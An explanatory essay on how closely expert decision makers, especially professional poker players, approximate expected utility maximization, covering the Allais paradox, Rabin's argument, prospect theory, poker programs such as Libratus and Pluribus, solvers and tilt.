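# How closely do expert human decision makers approximate expected utility maximization?

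## What would it mean for an expert to maximize expected utility, and how is closeness measured?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who follows it gives each possible outcome a number for how much they value it (its utility). For each option, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli used an early form of the idea in 1738. He observed that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 and that a poor man could not, because each ducat matters more to someone who has few. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, philosophers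 have since mostly treated it as a theory of how people should decide, while economists have often used it to describe or predict how people do decide.

Expected utility maximization fails in well-known ways to describe how ordinary people make decisions. Poker professionals, traders, military planners and skilled forecasters might come closer to it, since they face risky decisions daily and have strong reasons to get them right. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as maximizing expected utility and how we measure closeness to it.

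Four things tend to run together here. A gambler who gives a fair coin a 70% chance of heads and a 30% chance of tails has consistent beliefs, because the two numbers add up to 100%, but not accurate ones. The same gambler may have perfectly consistent preferences, always taking the better bet by those mistaken odds, and so maximize expected utility to the letter while going broke. All of it may happen by habit, with no arithmetic. Accurate beliefs, consistent beliefs, consistent preferences and explicit calculation are separate achievements, and a person can have almost any of them without the others. (Researchers use the word "coherence" for consistency of both kinds, in beliefs and in preferences.)

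### The formula and the axioms

Take an option A whose possible outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its expected utility is

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

where u is the function that turns outcomes into utilities. If u(x) is simply the amount of money, the formula gives the expected value, or average payoff.

The Stanford entry illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella in hand, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whether or not it rains, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score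 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice that maximizes expected utility therefore depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their ranking.

Lotteries can be used to measure how far apart outcomes are on a person's utility scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, we raise the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 75%, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

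Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which such a scale exists. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, states them in a form that became usual a few years later. Preferences must be complete, meaning that of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, the agent likes A at least as much as C. Completeness and transitivity are together called the "ordering" axioms. Preferences must be continuous, which roughly rules out prizes so good or disasters so bad that no mixture of chances could balance them, so the traveller's 75% has to exist. Finally, they must satisfy independence, which means that a preference between two lotteries must not change when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. An agent meets these conditions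 if and only if there is some utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

In this version the probabilities are given with the problem, as they are in roulette. Hardly any expert works under such conditions. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's agent chooses among acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If these choices obey Savage's axioms, an observer can infer from them a utility function and a single set of probabilities, which are the agent's degrees of belief. The axioms don't require those probabilities to match how often events actually happen, so an expert could satisfy all of the axioms and still forecast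 very badly.

### An Allais pair

The most famous departures concern independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the first example in 1952, with prizes in the hundreds of millions of francs. The economists List and Haigh later put a much smaller version to traders at the Chicago Board of Trade and to students, and *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles* gives their gambles:

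| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $7 for certain (expected value $7.00) | 75% chance of $7, 20% of $10, 5% of nothing ($7.25) |
| Second choice | 25% chance of $7, otherwise nothing ($1.75) | 20% chance of $10, otherwise nothing ($2.00) |

Many people prefer the certain $7 in the first choice and the chance of $10 in the second. A draw from 100 tickets shows why this combination violates independence. In each choice, 75 of the tickets pay the same amount under both options, $7 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so only the other 25 tickets matter. Those 25 are identical in both choices. The safer option pays $7 on all of them, while the riskier one pays $10 on 20 of them and nothing on five. Whichever option someone prefers on those 25 tickets, they should take it both times.

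The algebra also shows that no utility function is consistent with both choices. Choosing the certain $7 means that u(7) > 0.75u(7) + 0.20u(10) + 0.05u(0), which simplifies to 0.25u(7) > 0.20u(10) + 0.05u(0). Choosing the 20% chance of $10 means that 0.20u(10) + 0.80u(0) > 0.25u(7) + 0.75u(0), which simplifies to the opposite, 0.20u(10) + 0.05u(0) > 0.25u(7).

The violation costs little, though, because the riskier option in each choice is worth only $0.25 more on average. A person who follows the popular pattern, taking the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other, gives up $0.25 of expected value compared with someone who takes the riskier option twice. A person who takes the safer option twice gives up $0.50 but violates no axiom. Ranking these two people by violations therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by expected value lost.

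*Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* reports the answers of 1,199 Japanese twins to a problem of this kind. About 49% gave the popular inconsistent pair of answers, 6% gave the reverse inconsistent pair, and 44% were consistent. Carelessness alone is a poor explanation, because if people had consistent preferences and made mistakes equally often on each question, the two inconsistent pairs would be about equally common. The first answer also hardly predicted the second. Of the twins who took the certain prize first, 27% took the safer gamble second, compared with 19% of the other twins.

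Still, the effect depends on the design of the gambles. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding" (cited in Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025, *Ever Since Allais*). It tends to appear when some probabilities are very small, or when the payoffs are high and hypothetical.

People also dispute whether the popular answers are mistakes. Allais thought they were not, and Mongin's history shows that he was making a claim about what a rational person may choose and had little interest in describing what real people do. Savage gave the popular answers when Allais posed such questions to him in 1952, but on reflection he decided they were an error and corrected them. Decision theorists have since built theories that permit Allais's choices, and philosophers continue to criticize those theories. *Choosing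 how to choose* argues that any such theory undermines itself.

### Choosing as if one calculated

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives numerical utilities from an agent's preferences, and the agent doesn't need to know them. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, whatever the procedure, and says that rational people merely act as if they maximized it.

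Dembo and colleagues had students spread a budget over three securities, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely events, at prices that changed from round to round. One student spent roughly the same amount on each security every time. This rule requires only dividing the budget by three, but it is exactly how someone with the utility function u(x) = log x would maximize expected utility. Another student put nearly everything into whichever security was cheapest, as a maximizer of expected value would. So a poker player who reports never calculating expected utilities may still be maximizing them. A planner with a spreadsheet full of probabilities and payoffs, on the other hand, may make choices that no single utility function fits.

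The difficulty with "as if" is that it can be too easy to satisfy. For the person who takes the certain $7 and then the 20% chance of $10, ending up with nothing may be worse after turning down a sure $7 than when a win was unlikely all along. *Counterfactual Desirability* describes this as a common way to make sense of Allais's choices. If this explanation is right, "nothing" names two outcomes with different utilities, so the u(0) terms in the algebra no longer match and the contradiction disappears. The philosopher John Broome defends this kind of redescription in a related case, arguing that if the other options on offer change how a person sees an option, a full description of that option should include the change.

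If outcomes can be described in enough detail, no behavior can contradict the theory. An analyst could describe each outcome as "this prize, picked from that menu on that day" and assign utility 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to everything else. Any behavior would then maximize expected utility. In the discussion under the forum post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, one commenter defended utility models because they can represent any computable agent. Another replied that building such a model requires already knowing what the agent would do in every situation, and then "there's nothing left that the utility function can tell you".

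Any real test of whether experts maximize expected utility therefore adds restrictions to the axioms, usually that outcomes are sums of money, that more money is better, and that the utility function stays the same from one choice to the next. Someone who fails the test may have violated the axioms or only one of these added restrictions.

### Rabin's argument and prospect theory

A common additional assumption is that the outcome is a person's total wealth. People are then risk averse only because an extra dollar matters less the richer they are, which makes the utility function concave, meaning that it flattens as wealth grows. This explains well enough why people insure their houses, but Rabin (2000) showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that it cannot explain why they turn down small bets.

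Suppose someone with wealth W refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The eleven dollars above W then add no more utility than the ten dollars below it, so each dollar above is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each dollar below. Because the curve only ever flattens, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 of the dollar at W − 10. If the person would refuse the same bet when $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by another factor of 10/11 over the next $21, and so on up the scale. At W + 220 a dollar is worth at most 3/20 of the dollar at W − 10. At W + 880 it is worth at most 1/2,000. Nobody's need for money fades that fast. Rabin's theorem, which appeared in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, holds for every concave utility function, and it has consequences like these:

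| Someone who always refuses an even chance to … | … must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any sum whatever |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum whatever |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum whatever |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum whatever |

This result depends partly on the assumption that the person always refuses the $100/$105 bet, but less than one might think. Suppose a person is certain to refuse the bet only while their wealth is below $350,000, and above that level may have any attitude to risk except a liking for it. With $340,000, that person must still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

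Choosing the safer option both times in the Allais pair above breaks no axiom. But someone with logarithmic utility, a standard way to model caution, would prefer a sure $7 to an 80% chance of $10 only if their total wealth were less than about $5. For anyone wealthier who judges outcomes by total wealth, the riskier option is the sensible answer in both choices.

The axioms never mention total wealth, so a defender of the theory can avoid Rabin's result by letting utility depend on the gain or loss from each bet. But then the same final bank balance has different utilities depending on where the person started, so there is no longer one fixed scale for outcomes. A commenter on the forum post objected that a decision analyst whose client refused such a bet would try to change the client's mind, not record the refusal as a considered preference. The commenter was defending the theory as advice,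 while conceding that it doesn't describe such choices. Others in the thread noted that people may suspect a stranger who offers favorable odds, and a refusal for that reason reflects their beliefs about the bet and doesn't reveal their attitude to risk.

Giving up independence is not enough to solve the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Rabin's own explanation was loss aversion, which is a part of prospect theory, the descriptive model that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory a person values a gamble at roughly

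V = Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ − r)

where r is a reference point, usually what the person has now. Outcomes count as gains or losses from that point (reference dependence). The function v is steeper for losses than for gains, so that losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases (loss aversion). And the function w distorts the probabilities, giving small ones too much weight and treating certainty as special. The distortion accounts for the Allais pair. Moving from the safer to the riskier option lowers the chance of winning something by five percentage points in both choices, but the drop from 100% to 95% weighs more than the drop from 25% to 20%.

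Loss aversion can explain the choices in Rabin's examples. A loss-averse person may refuse a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, yet accept a bundle of a hundred such bets. The bundle has an expected gain of $5,000 and a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing any money. A person who valued only total wealth and refused the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth would have to refuse the bundle too.

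When each bet is small relative to the expert's wealth, or to the capital of the firm that employs them, maximizing expected utility is nearly the same as maximizing expected value. Marked caution over such bets is therefore evidence against expected utility maximization, at least when utility is defined over total wealth. Expected value is no longer a suitable benchmark when the stakes could ruin the expert, because caution may then maximize expected utility.

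### Yardsticks

The simplest measure counts how many people, or how many choices, violate an axiom. This count is easy to report, but it doesn't measure how large the violations are. It can also become enormous because a few bad choices can combine with the rest to form many cycles of contradictory choices. Dembo and colleagues gave each of their students 50 budgets to spend and counted these cycles in the student's purchases. The median student had seven, while a student at the 90th percentile had 181,655.

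A second approach measures how much money the violations cost. In the Allais pair, the cost is 25 cents. Philosophers describe a more dramatic case, the money pump, in which someone offers a series of trades to a person with circular preferences. The person finds each trade acceptable, but the series ends in a sure loss. How much an inconsistent expert actually loses depends on whether anyone can exploit the inconsistency.

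Economists who study choices from budgets mostly use an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. For example, suppose a bettor can buy red tickets, which pay $3 if a coin lands heads, and blue tickets, which pay $3 if it lands tails. On Monday red tickets cost $1 and blue ones $2, and the bettor spends $100 on 20 red and 40 blue. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the bettor spends $100 on 40 red and 20 blue. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only $80 on Monday, so the bettor showed a preference for Monday's bundle by buying it instead. But Monday's bundle would have cost only $80 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's purchase shows the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with money fits both purchases. Afriat's index is the largest fraction to which the budgets can be shrunk so that no such contradictions remain. Here it is 0.80, because each bundle costs $80 on the other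 day and so is no longer cheaper than the shrunken budget. One minus the index, or 20%, is the share of the money that the bettor may be wasting through inconsistency.

The index is conveniently measured in money, and small mistakes lower it only slightly. But because it depends on the worst contradiction in the record, a single wild choice can greatly lower an otherwise good score. Its basic form also puts few limits on what the person can want, so a bettor who bought only red tickets at every price would score a perfect 1.

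When analysts can compute the best strategy, they can measure how much an expert loses by departing from it. Poker software can compute a good approximation of the best strategy for many situations, so a player's shortfall can be expressed as money per hand. This measure can identify players who are perfectly consistent but lose steadily, which testing the axioms alone would miss. But the analyst has to supply the utility function, which is normally just money. A deliberate preference for lower risk then counts as a loss, and the measure combines the effects of bad beliefs, bad arithmetic and odd preferences without separating them.

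### How ordinary people score

The most thorough baseline comes from the budget experiment already mentioned, for which Dembo and colleagues recruited 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA. Each student made 50 allocations among the three securities, knowing that the three events were equally likely, and the computer paid out one randomly selected round. The researchers then computed three increasingly strict versions of Afriat's index for each student. The first requires only that some utility function fit the choices. The second also requires that the function respect dominance, meaning that it never ranks a gamble above another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. With equally likely events, anyone who buys more of a more expensive security than of a cheaper one violates this requirement, since swapping the quantities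 would give the same odds for less money. The third requires a function of the expected utility form, which adds independence.

| What has to fit the choices | Median score | Students above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 0.968 | 63.1% |
| A utility function that respects dominance | 0.898 | 28.0% |
| An expected utility function | 0.874 | 16.1% |

By the strictest measure, the median student forfeited up to about 13% of the money available. Most of that shortfall already appeared when the test required only ordering and dominance, before independence was added. For 85.1% of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the further gap between the dominance and expected utility scores, and for 74.4% it was at least twice as large. The later version of prospect theory and most other rivals of expected utility drop independence but keep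 ordering and dominance, so for these students they drop the axiom that mattered least. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) has the same conclusion.

The test had some power to detect failures of independence. Among simulated students who chose at random but always respected dominance, only slightly more than 20% scored above 0.9 for expected utility. With two securities instead of three, more than 80% did, so earlier two-security experiments could hardly have distinguished between the theories.

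The design still favors expected utility in one way, because its three equally likely events exclude the very small probabilities and near-certainties at which Allais's effect is strongest. The researchers also looked at 46 people who had faced two events of unequal probability, and in that small group departures from independence were about as large as among the other participants. The finding is best read as a claim about everyday portfolio choices, and it may not hold for the long shots and rare disasters that many experts deal with.

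Savage's version of the theory, subjective expected utility, fits people's choices less well. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) ran a similar exercise with students at Irvine and a large panel of Americans, but did not tell them the probabilities. Participants bet on draws from an urn or on the path of a simulated stock price. Most made choices that some utility function could fit, but the vast majority did not fit subjective expected utility, even allowing for small mistakes. They bought less of what became more expensive, as the theory predicts, but did not adjust enough. The results differ from those for the Berkeley and UCLA students partly because the two teams used different measures and Echenique and colleagues also assumed that nobody likes risk. They also differ partly because people who aren't told the probabilities have to keep their beliefs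 consistent as well as their preferences, which is much closer to the position of a trader or a military planner. In the American panel, people who knew more about finance were closer to the theory, while age and cognitive ability made no difference.

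## How close is professional poker play to the best available strategy?

Poker suits this question better than most professions. The payoffs are in money, similar decisions come up thousands of times, and a player can calculate many of the probabilities from the cards in view. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player gets two private cards, and all players share up to five public cards. There are up to four rounds of betting, in which a player can fold (give up the hand and whatever they have already bet), call (match the last bet) or raise. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins.

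Money is also a fairly good measure of utility for professionals, because they try to keep a reserve large enough to survive long runs of bad luck and so seldom risk much of their wealth on a single hand. Expected value is therefore a suitable benchmark for their play.

Because of luck, a professional's winnings are a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues (2020), in *Poker as a Domain of Expertise*, simulated 900 equally skilled players, each good enough to win three big blinds per 100 hands on average. (The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand, and players use it as a unit of money.) After 200,000 hands, the luckiest player had won more than 15,000 big blinds and the unluckiest had lost about 5,000. Luck matters less in comparisons between the best and worst players, where skill outweighs it after about 1,500 hands.

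### Equilibrium play and the best reply

Two different strategies could be called the best. One is an equilibrium strategy, which no player can gain by abandoning while the others keep to theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing rock, paper or scissors at random, each with probability 1/3. The computer scientists Brown and Sandholm explain its appeal in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as neither side has a built-in advantage or the two take turns having it.

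Expected utility theory instead requires a player to choose the action with the highest expected value given their beliefs, including beliefs about how this particular opponent plays. Against someone who always throws rock, the best reply is to throw paper every time, which wins every round, while the equilibrium strategy only breaks even. Poker players call this kind of adjustment exploitative play. Its weakness is that the opponent may notice and start throwing scissors.

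### A bet on the final round

Suppose the pot holds 100 and a player bets 100 on the final round. The opponent can call, risking 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If the opponent's chance of having the better hand is p, calling earns 200p − 100(1 − p) = 300p − 100 on average, so it is profitable only if p is above 1/3.

Now suppose the bettor has a worthless hand, so the bet is a pure bluff. It wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff earns 100f − 100(1 − f) = 200f − 100 on average. It breaks even if the opponent folds half the time and earns 20 if the opponent folds 60% of the time.

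A simplified game shows how these thresholds produce an equilibrium. The bettor holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, while the opponent always holds something in between and can only call or fold. In equilibrium the bettor bets with every strong hand and bluffs with half of the worthless ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. The opponent folds half the time, so the bettor does equally well by bluffing or giving up. The bettor's average winnings, counting the 100 already in the pot, are as follows:

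| Share of worthless hands the bettor bluffs with | Opponent folds 50% | Opponent folds 60% | Opponent never folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 75 | 80 | 50 |
| None | 75 | 70 | 100 |

The equilibrium strategy earns 75 against all three opponents. Bluffing with everything is the best reply to an opponent who folds too often, but its average falls to 50 if that opponent stops folding. A player who knows that the opponent folds 60% of the time, and expects that to continue, should bluff with everything. An analyst who used the equilibrium strategy as the benchmark would count this as a mistake.

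Accurate beliefs matter as much as consistent choices here. Someone who thinks an opponent folds 60% of the time, when the true figure is 45%, will bluff at every opportunity and lose 10 each time on average, even though each bluff maximizes expected value by their own estimates. Good players randomize, which helps only because opponents learn. For a player with fixed beliefs about the opponent, mixing two actions is never better than always taking the better one.

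### Matches against programs

The best-known measurements of professionals come from no-limit hold'em matches against three programs between 2016 and 2019. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The programs played approximate equilibrium strategies in the two-player game and a strategy computed by similar methods in the six-player game, and they made little or no attempt to exploit their opponents. Researchers report the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, folding every hand of the two-player game loses 750, and professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable. As late as 2015, a team of professionals beat a program called Claudico by 91.

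| Program | Professionals | Hands | Program's margin per hand (thousandths of a big blind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 (p = 0.0002) |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13, five at a time against one copy | 10,000 | 48 ± 49 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 2, each alone against five copies | 10,000 | 32 ± 29 |

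The ± figures are 95% intervals. Those for Pluribus are calculated from the published standard errors. The DeepStack and Pluribus margins are corrected for luck.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports matches between a poker program and players recruited from 17 countries, who were each asked to play 3,000 hands. The program won by 492 ± 220 per hand before correction. The researchers then used a method called AIVAT to subtract the estimated effects of the deal and the program's own random choices, which leaves the expected result unchanged but removes much of the noise. Martin Sturc finished ahead by 515 per hand in chips, but his corrected result was an estimated loss of 70 ± 119. That was the best corrected result among the 11 players who completed their hands, and the only one statistically compatible with breaking even. The average loss in this group was 394.

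Correcting for the cards alone would not have been enough. Cloud and Laber (2020) reanalyzed the DeepStack hands in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* and estimated that the cards by themselves typically explained no more than 2% of the variation in a player's profit per hand. Most of the rest came from the players' choices, some of them random, and from how those choices combined with the cards.

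DeepStack's margin probably exaggerates the weakness of the best professionals. Its opponents were self-described professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game. They could play up to four games at once. Only the top three finishers won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so players with no hope of a prize had no financial reason to concentrate.

The Libratus match was a harder test for the program. Brown and Sandholm (2017) recruited four leading specialists for 20 days and set aside $200,000 to pay them. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer among the four. Libratus beat all four, by an average of $14.70 a hand if the big blind is $100. The p-value, which treats the hands as independent, implies an uncertainty of roughly $8 either way. Each night, the program worked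 out replies to some of the bet sizes the professionals had used most, so the weaknesses they found didn't necessarily last.

The evidence from Pluribus, which played six-player poker, is weaker. Its opponents had each won more than $1 million at poker, but the significance tests tested only whether the program was ahead. A two-sided interval for its win rate against five professionals at a time just includes zero. Two professionals each played alone against five copies of the program. Darren Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 22), and Chris Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20).

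Paterson and Sanders (2025) criticize these trials in *Playing the Player*. They built a rival program that looks for opponents' mistakes, so they have a stake in the argument. They correctly point out that Pluribus lost chips before the correction for luck, but with the swings typical of hold'em, a raw result over 10,000 hands has a standard error of about 80, larger than the margin in question. They also describe AIVAT as a score for how closely Pluribus followed its own model of perfect play, but it is an unbiased estimate of winnings.

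Their other objections are stronger. The professionals risked none of their own money, and a player who has fallen behind while competing for a bonus may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Brown and Sandholm reduced this problem in the Pluribus match by not telling the players one another's scores. The Libratus hands were never released, so outsiders can't check which mistakes the specialists made.

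Professionals have trained with better software since these results were recorded, so the old margins don't measure how far professionals are from the best available strategy today.

### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is the amount it would lose, compared with an equilibrium strategy, to an opponent who knew it completely and chose the best reply. If the four specialists had played fixed strategies, their loss to Libratus would mean their average exploitability was at least about 147, because a perfectly informed opponent would have done at least as well as Libratus. But the match sets no upper limit on their exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who almost always throws rock. This player ties on average with an equilibrium player, yet would lose nearly every round to someone who always throws paper.

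The same thing happened with earlier poker programs. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested them with a simple exploiter called local best response. The exploiter has access to the probability that the program takes each action with each possible hand. After every action by the program, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each pair of cards. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming there will be no further bets. A perfect exploiter would win at least as much, so the winnings of local best response are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

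The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker championship finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling could test the programs in second and third place, Slumbot and Act1. The exploiter won about 4.02 big blinds per hand from Slumbot and 3.30 from Act1, over four times what each would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot was more exploitable than Act1 but had beaten it head to head. These programs treated similar hands as identical and considered only a few bet sizes to make the game small enough to solve, and the exploiter profited from the distinctions they ignored.

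When Moravčík and colleagues ran the same test on DeepStack, the exploiter found no weakness and lost at least 350 per hand. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack's strategy was close to an equilibrium, because the exploiter can miss weaknesses. When it played another program using a restricted set of bet sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although a perfect exploiter would have won 90.

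Nobody can run this test on a professional, because a person, unlike a program, can't report how often they would bluff with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Professionals may be highly exploitable in this sense, but they lose no money from it until an opponent finds the weakness.

With six players, the best strategy is less clearly defined. An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even. There may also be many equilibria, and if each player independently picks a strategy from a different one, the combination may not be an equilibrium. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm aimed only to beat strong humans consistently. The winning margin of their program Pluribus therefore compares it with a particular group of people and doesn't measure how far those people were from optimal play.

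### How professionals use solvers

A solver is software that computes approximate equilibrium strategies for poker situations, giving the frequency and expected value of each action for each hand a player might hold. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial solver for two-player situations that approximates an exact equilibrium to within 0.3% of the pot. The necessary computing power has become cheap. The basic strategy of the poker program Pluribus took eight days to compute on a single server, which would have cost about $144 to rent in 2019.

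Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes how solvers changed the way professionals study. Professionals memorize the computed strategy for simple, common situations. Rare and complicated situations are too numerous to memorize, so players look for general lessons in the solver's output. Liv Boeree, a former professional, said high-stakes players would "get eaten alive" if they didn't use solvers.

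Poker programs have confirmed some of professionals' beliefs about strategy and contradicted others. Pluribus learned by playing against itself, without human data, and its play supported the professional view that merely calling the big blind at the start of a hand is a mistake for almost everyone at the table. But it called a bet on one round and then opened the betting on the next far more often than professionals, who had a rule against doing so. Programs also play a wider range of hands in situations where human experts tend to fold.

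Professionals also depart from solver play on purpose. Scientific American gives the example of a player with a pair of sixes facing an all-in bet. The general strategy is to fold, but the player has noticed that this opponent often bets too much with mediocre hands, so calling may be better. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, said that players adjust less when they think the opponent is as good as they are. Some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium play and exploiting opponents only after watching them for a while. This is a cautious way to act on weak evidence, but an expected value maximizer would exploit the likely habits of an unknown opponent from the first hand, allowing for the chance that the opponent adapts.

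Professionals may have been better at exploiting opponents than the programs that beat them. According to Brown and Sandholm, as of 2019 programs needed data from too many hands to match people at this, except in small games. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents.

It's hard to say how much exploitative play earns. Paterson and Sanders ran their exploitative program for 64,267 hands against 7,159 people at the lowest stakes online. It won 13.8 big blinds per 100 hands before the site's fees and 3.0 after them, while the average player lost 13.0. Assuming typical swings, the standard error over that many hands is about 3 big blinds per 100, so the program clearly beat its opponents, but its profit after fees may have been luck. No equilibrium program played against the same people, so we can't tell how much of the profit came from exploiting them.

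### Errors in recent play

No one appears to have published a good measurement of how much today's professionals lose per decision compared with solver play. Wang and colleagues state that human play can deviate substantially from equilibrium and that people strongly tend to take the same action every time in a given situation, but they tested language models and did not measure professionals' errors.

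A useful study would measure how much expected value professionals lose, because counting how often they disagree with a solver would be misleading. When an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both have the same expected value against an equilibrium opponent. In the bluffing example, always bluffing and never bluffing both earn 75 against an opponent who folds half the time. The study would also have to separate mistakes from deliberate exploitation, which requires knowing what the player believed about the opponent. Most hands end without anyone showing their cards, so public records often omit the information needed to judge a decision. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposes a standard file format that could support an open database of hands, which would solve only part of the problem.

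A more direct approach would be to have professionals play many hands against a current solver and correct the results for luck. Researchers have done this with language models. Wang and colleagues report that the strongest model in one such benchmark, GPT-5.3, lost 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands, or 160 on the scale used above. That is close to what the specialists lost to Libratus, but the opponents were different programs, so this doesn't show that the players were equally good.

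The available experiments on human players use simpler problems with known answers. Palomäki and colleagues review two laboratory studies in which people who had played at least weekly for a year or more estimated the outcomes of bets better than less experienced players. In two online studies, people with more poker experience made more mathematically sound decisions. These results suggest that experience brings players closer to maximizing expected value, but they don't show how close professionals get, or whether professionals play as well after a large win or loss.

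## Do experienced poker players keep a stable attitude to risk?

Poker players call the frustration that leads to reckless, over-aggressive play "tilt", and it often follows a painful loss. A well-funded player who maximizes the expected utility of total wealth should not tilt, since one pot barely changes that wealth. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, drew this prediction from Rabin's argument and tested it on frequent online players. These players are good candidates for expected utility maximizers because they have long practice at calculating probabilities and expected values.

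### Play after wins and losses

*Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (Smith, Levere and Kurtzman, 2009) found that experienced players typically changed their style after winning or losing a big pot, and most notably became less cautious after a big loss. According to the summary in *Rational AI* (Haaf, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the study used data from the site Full Tilt and compared the same player's hands after wins and after losses. It measured looseness, the share of hands that a player chooses to play instead of folding at the start, and aggression, which depends on how often the player bets or raises instead of checking (declining to bet) or calling. Players were looser after losses than after wins, and less aggressive after big wins than after big losses.

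About two-thirds of players were looser after a loss than after a win, according to a book by Allison Schrager quoted on the blog The Irrelevant Investor. The book describes a study of more than 500,000 online hands, apparently this one. If wins and losses had no effect on how people played, the share would be about half.

Eil and Lien also used Full Tilt data. They studied playing style and estimated how a player's chance of ending a session depended on whether the player was winning or losing. Players who were behind played longer and more aggressively, which researchers call the break-even effect. Players who were ahead put in less effort and took fewer risks.

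Only half of this pattern fits the simplest version of loss aversion. Near the starting point, a bet can turn a gain into a loss, so a loss-averse player is cautious. When the player is well ahead or well behind, a single bet is less likely to cross the starting point, so the player should be less cautious. Players who were behind did become less cautious, but those who were ahead became more so. Eil and Lien compare the players who were ahead with workers who ease off once they have earned enough for the day.

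These patterns may not reflect a change in attitude to risk. Opponents who have just watched someone lose a big pot may expect wild play and call more often, and the player's best response is then a different strategy. A player could therefore change style while keeping the same utility function. Researchers can't see what the player expected the opponents to hold or do, as Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2024) note in *Skewness Preferences*. Decisions to quit are also hard to interpret. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, gives the example of a player who wins all of a weak opponent's chips and has less reason to stay because the opponent leaves. If the player had lost instead, the weak opponent would still be at the table, which is a good reason to continue.

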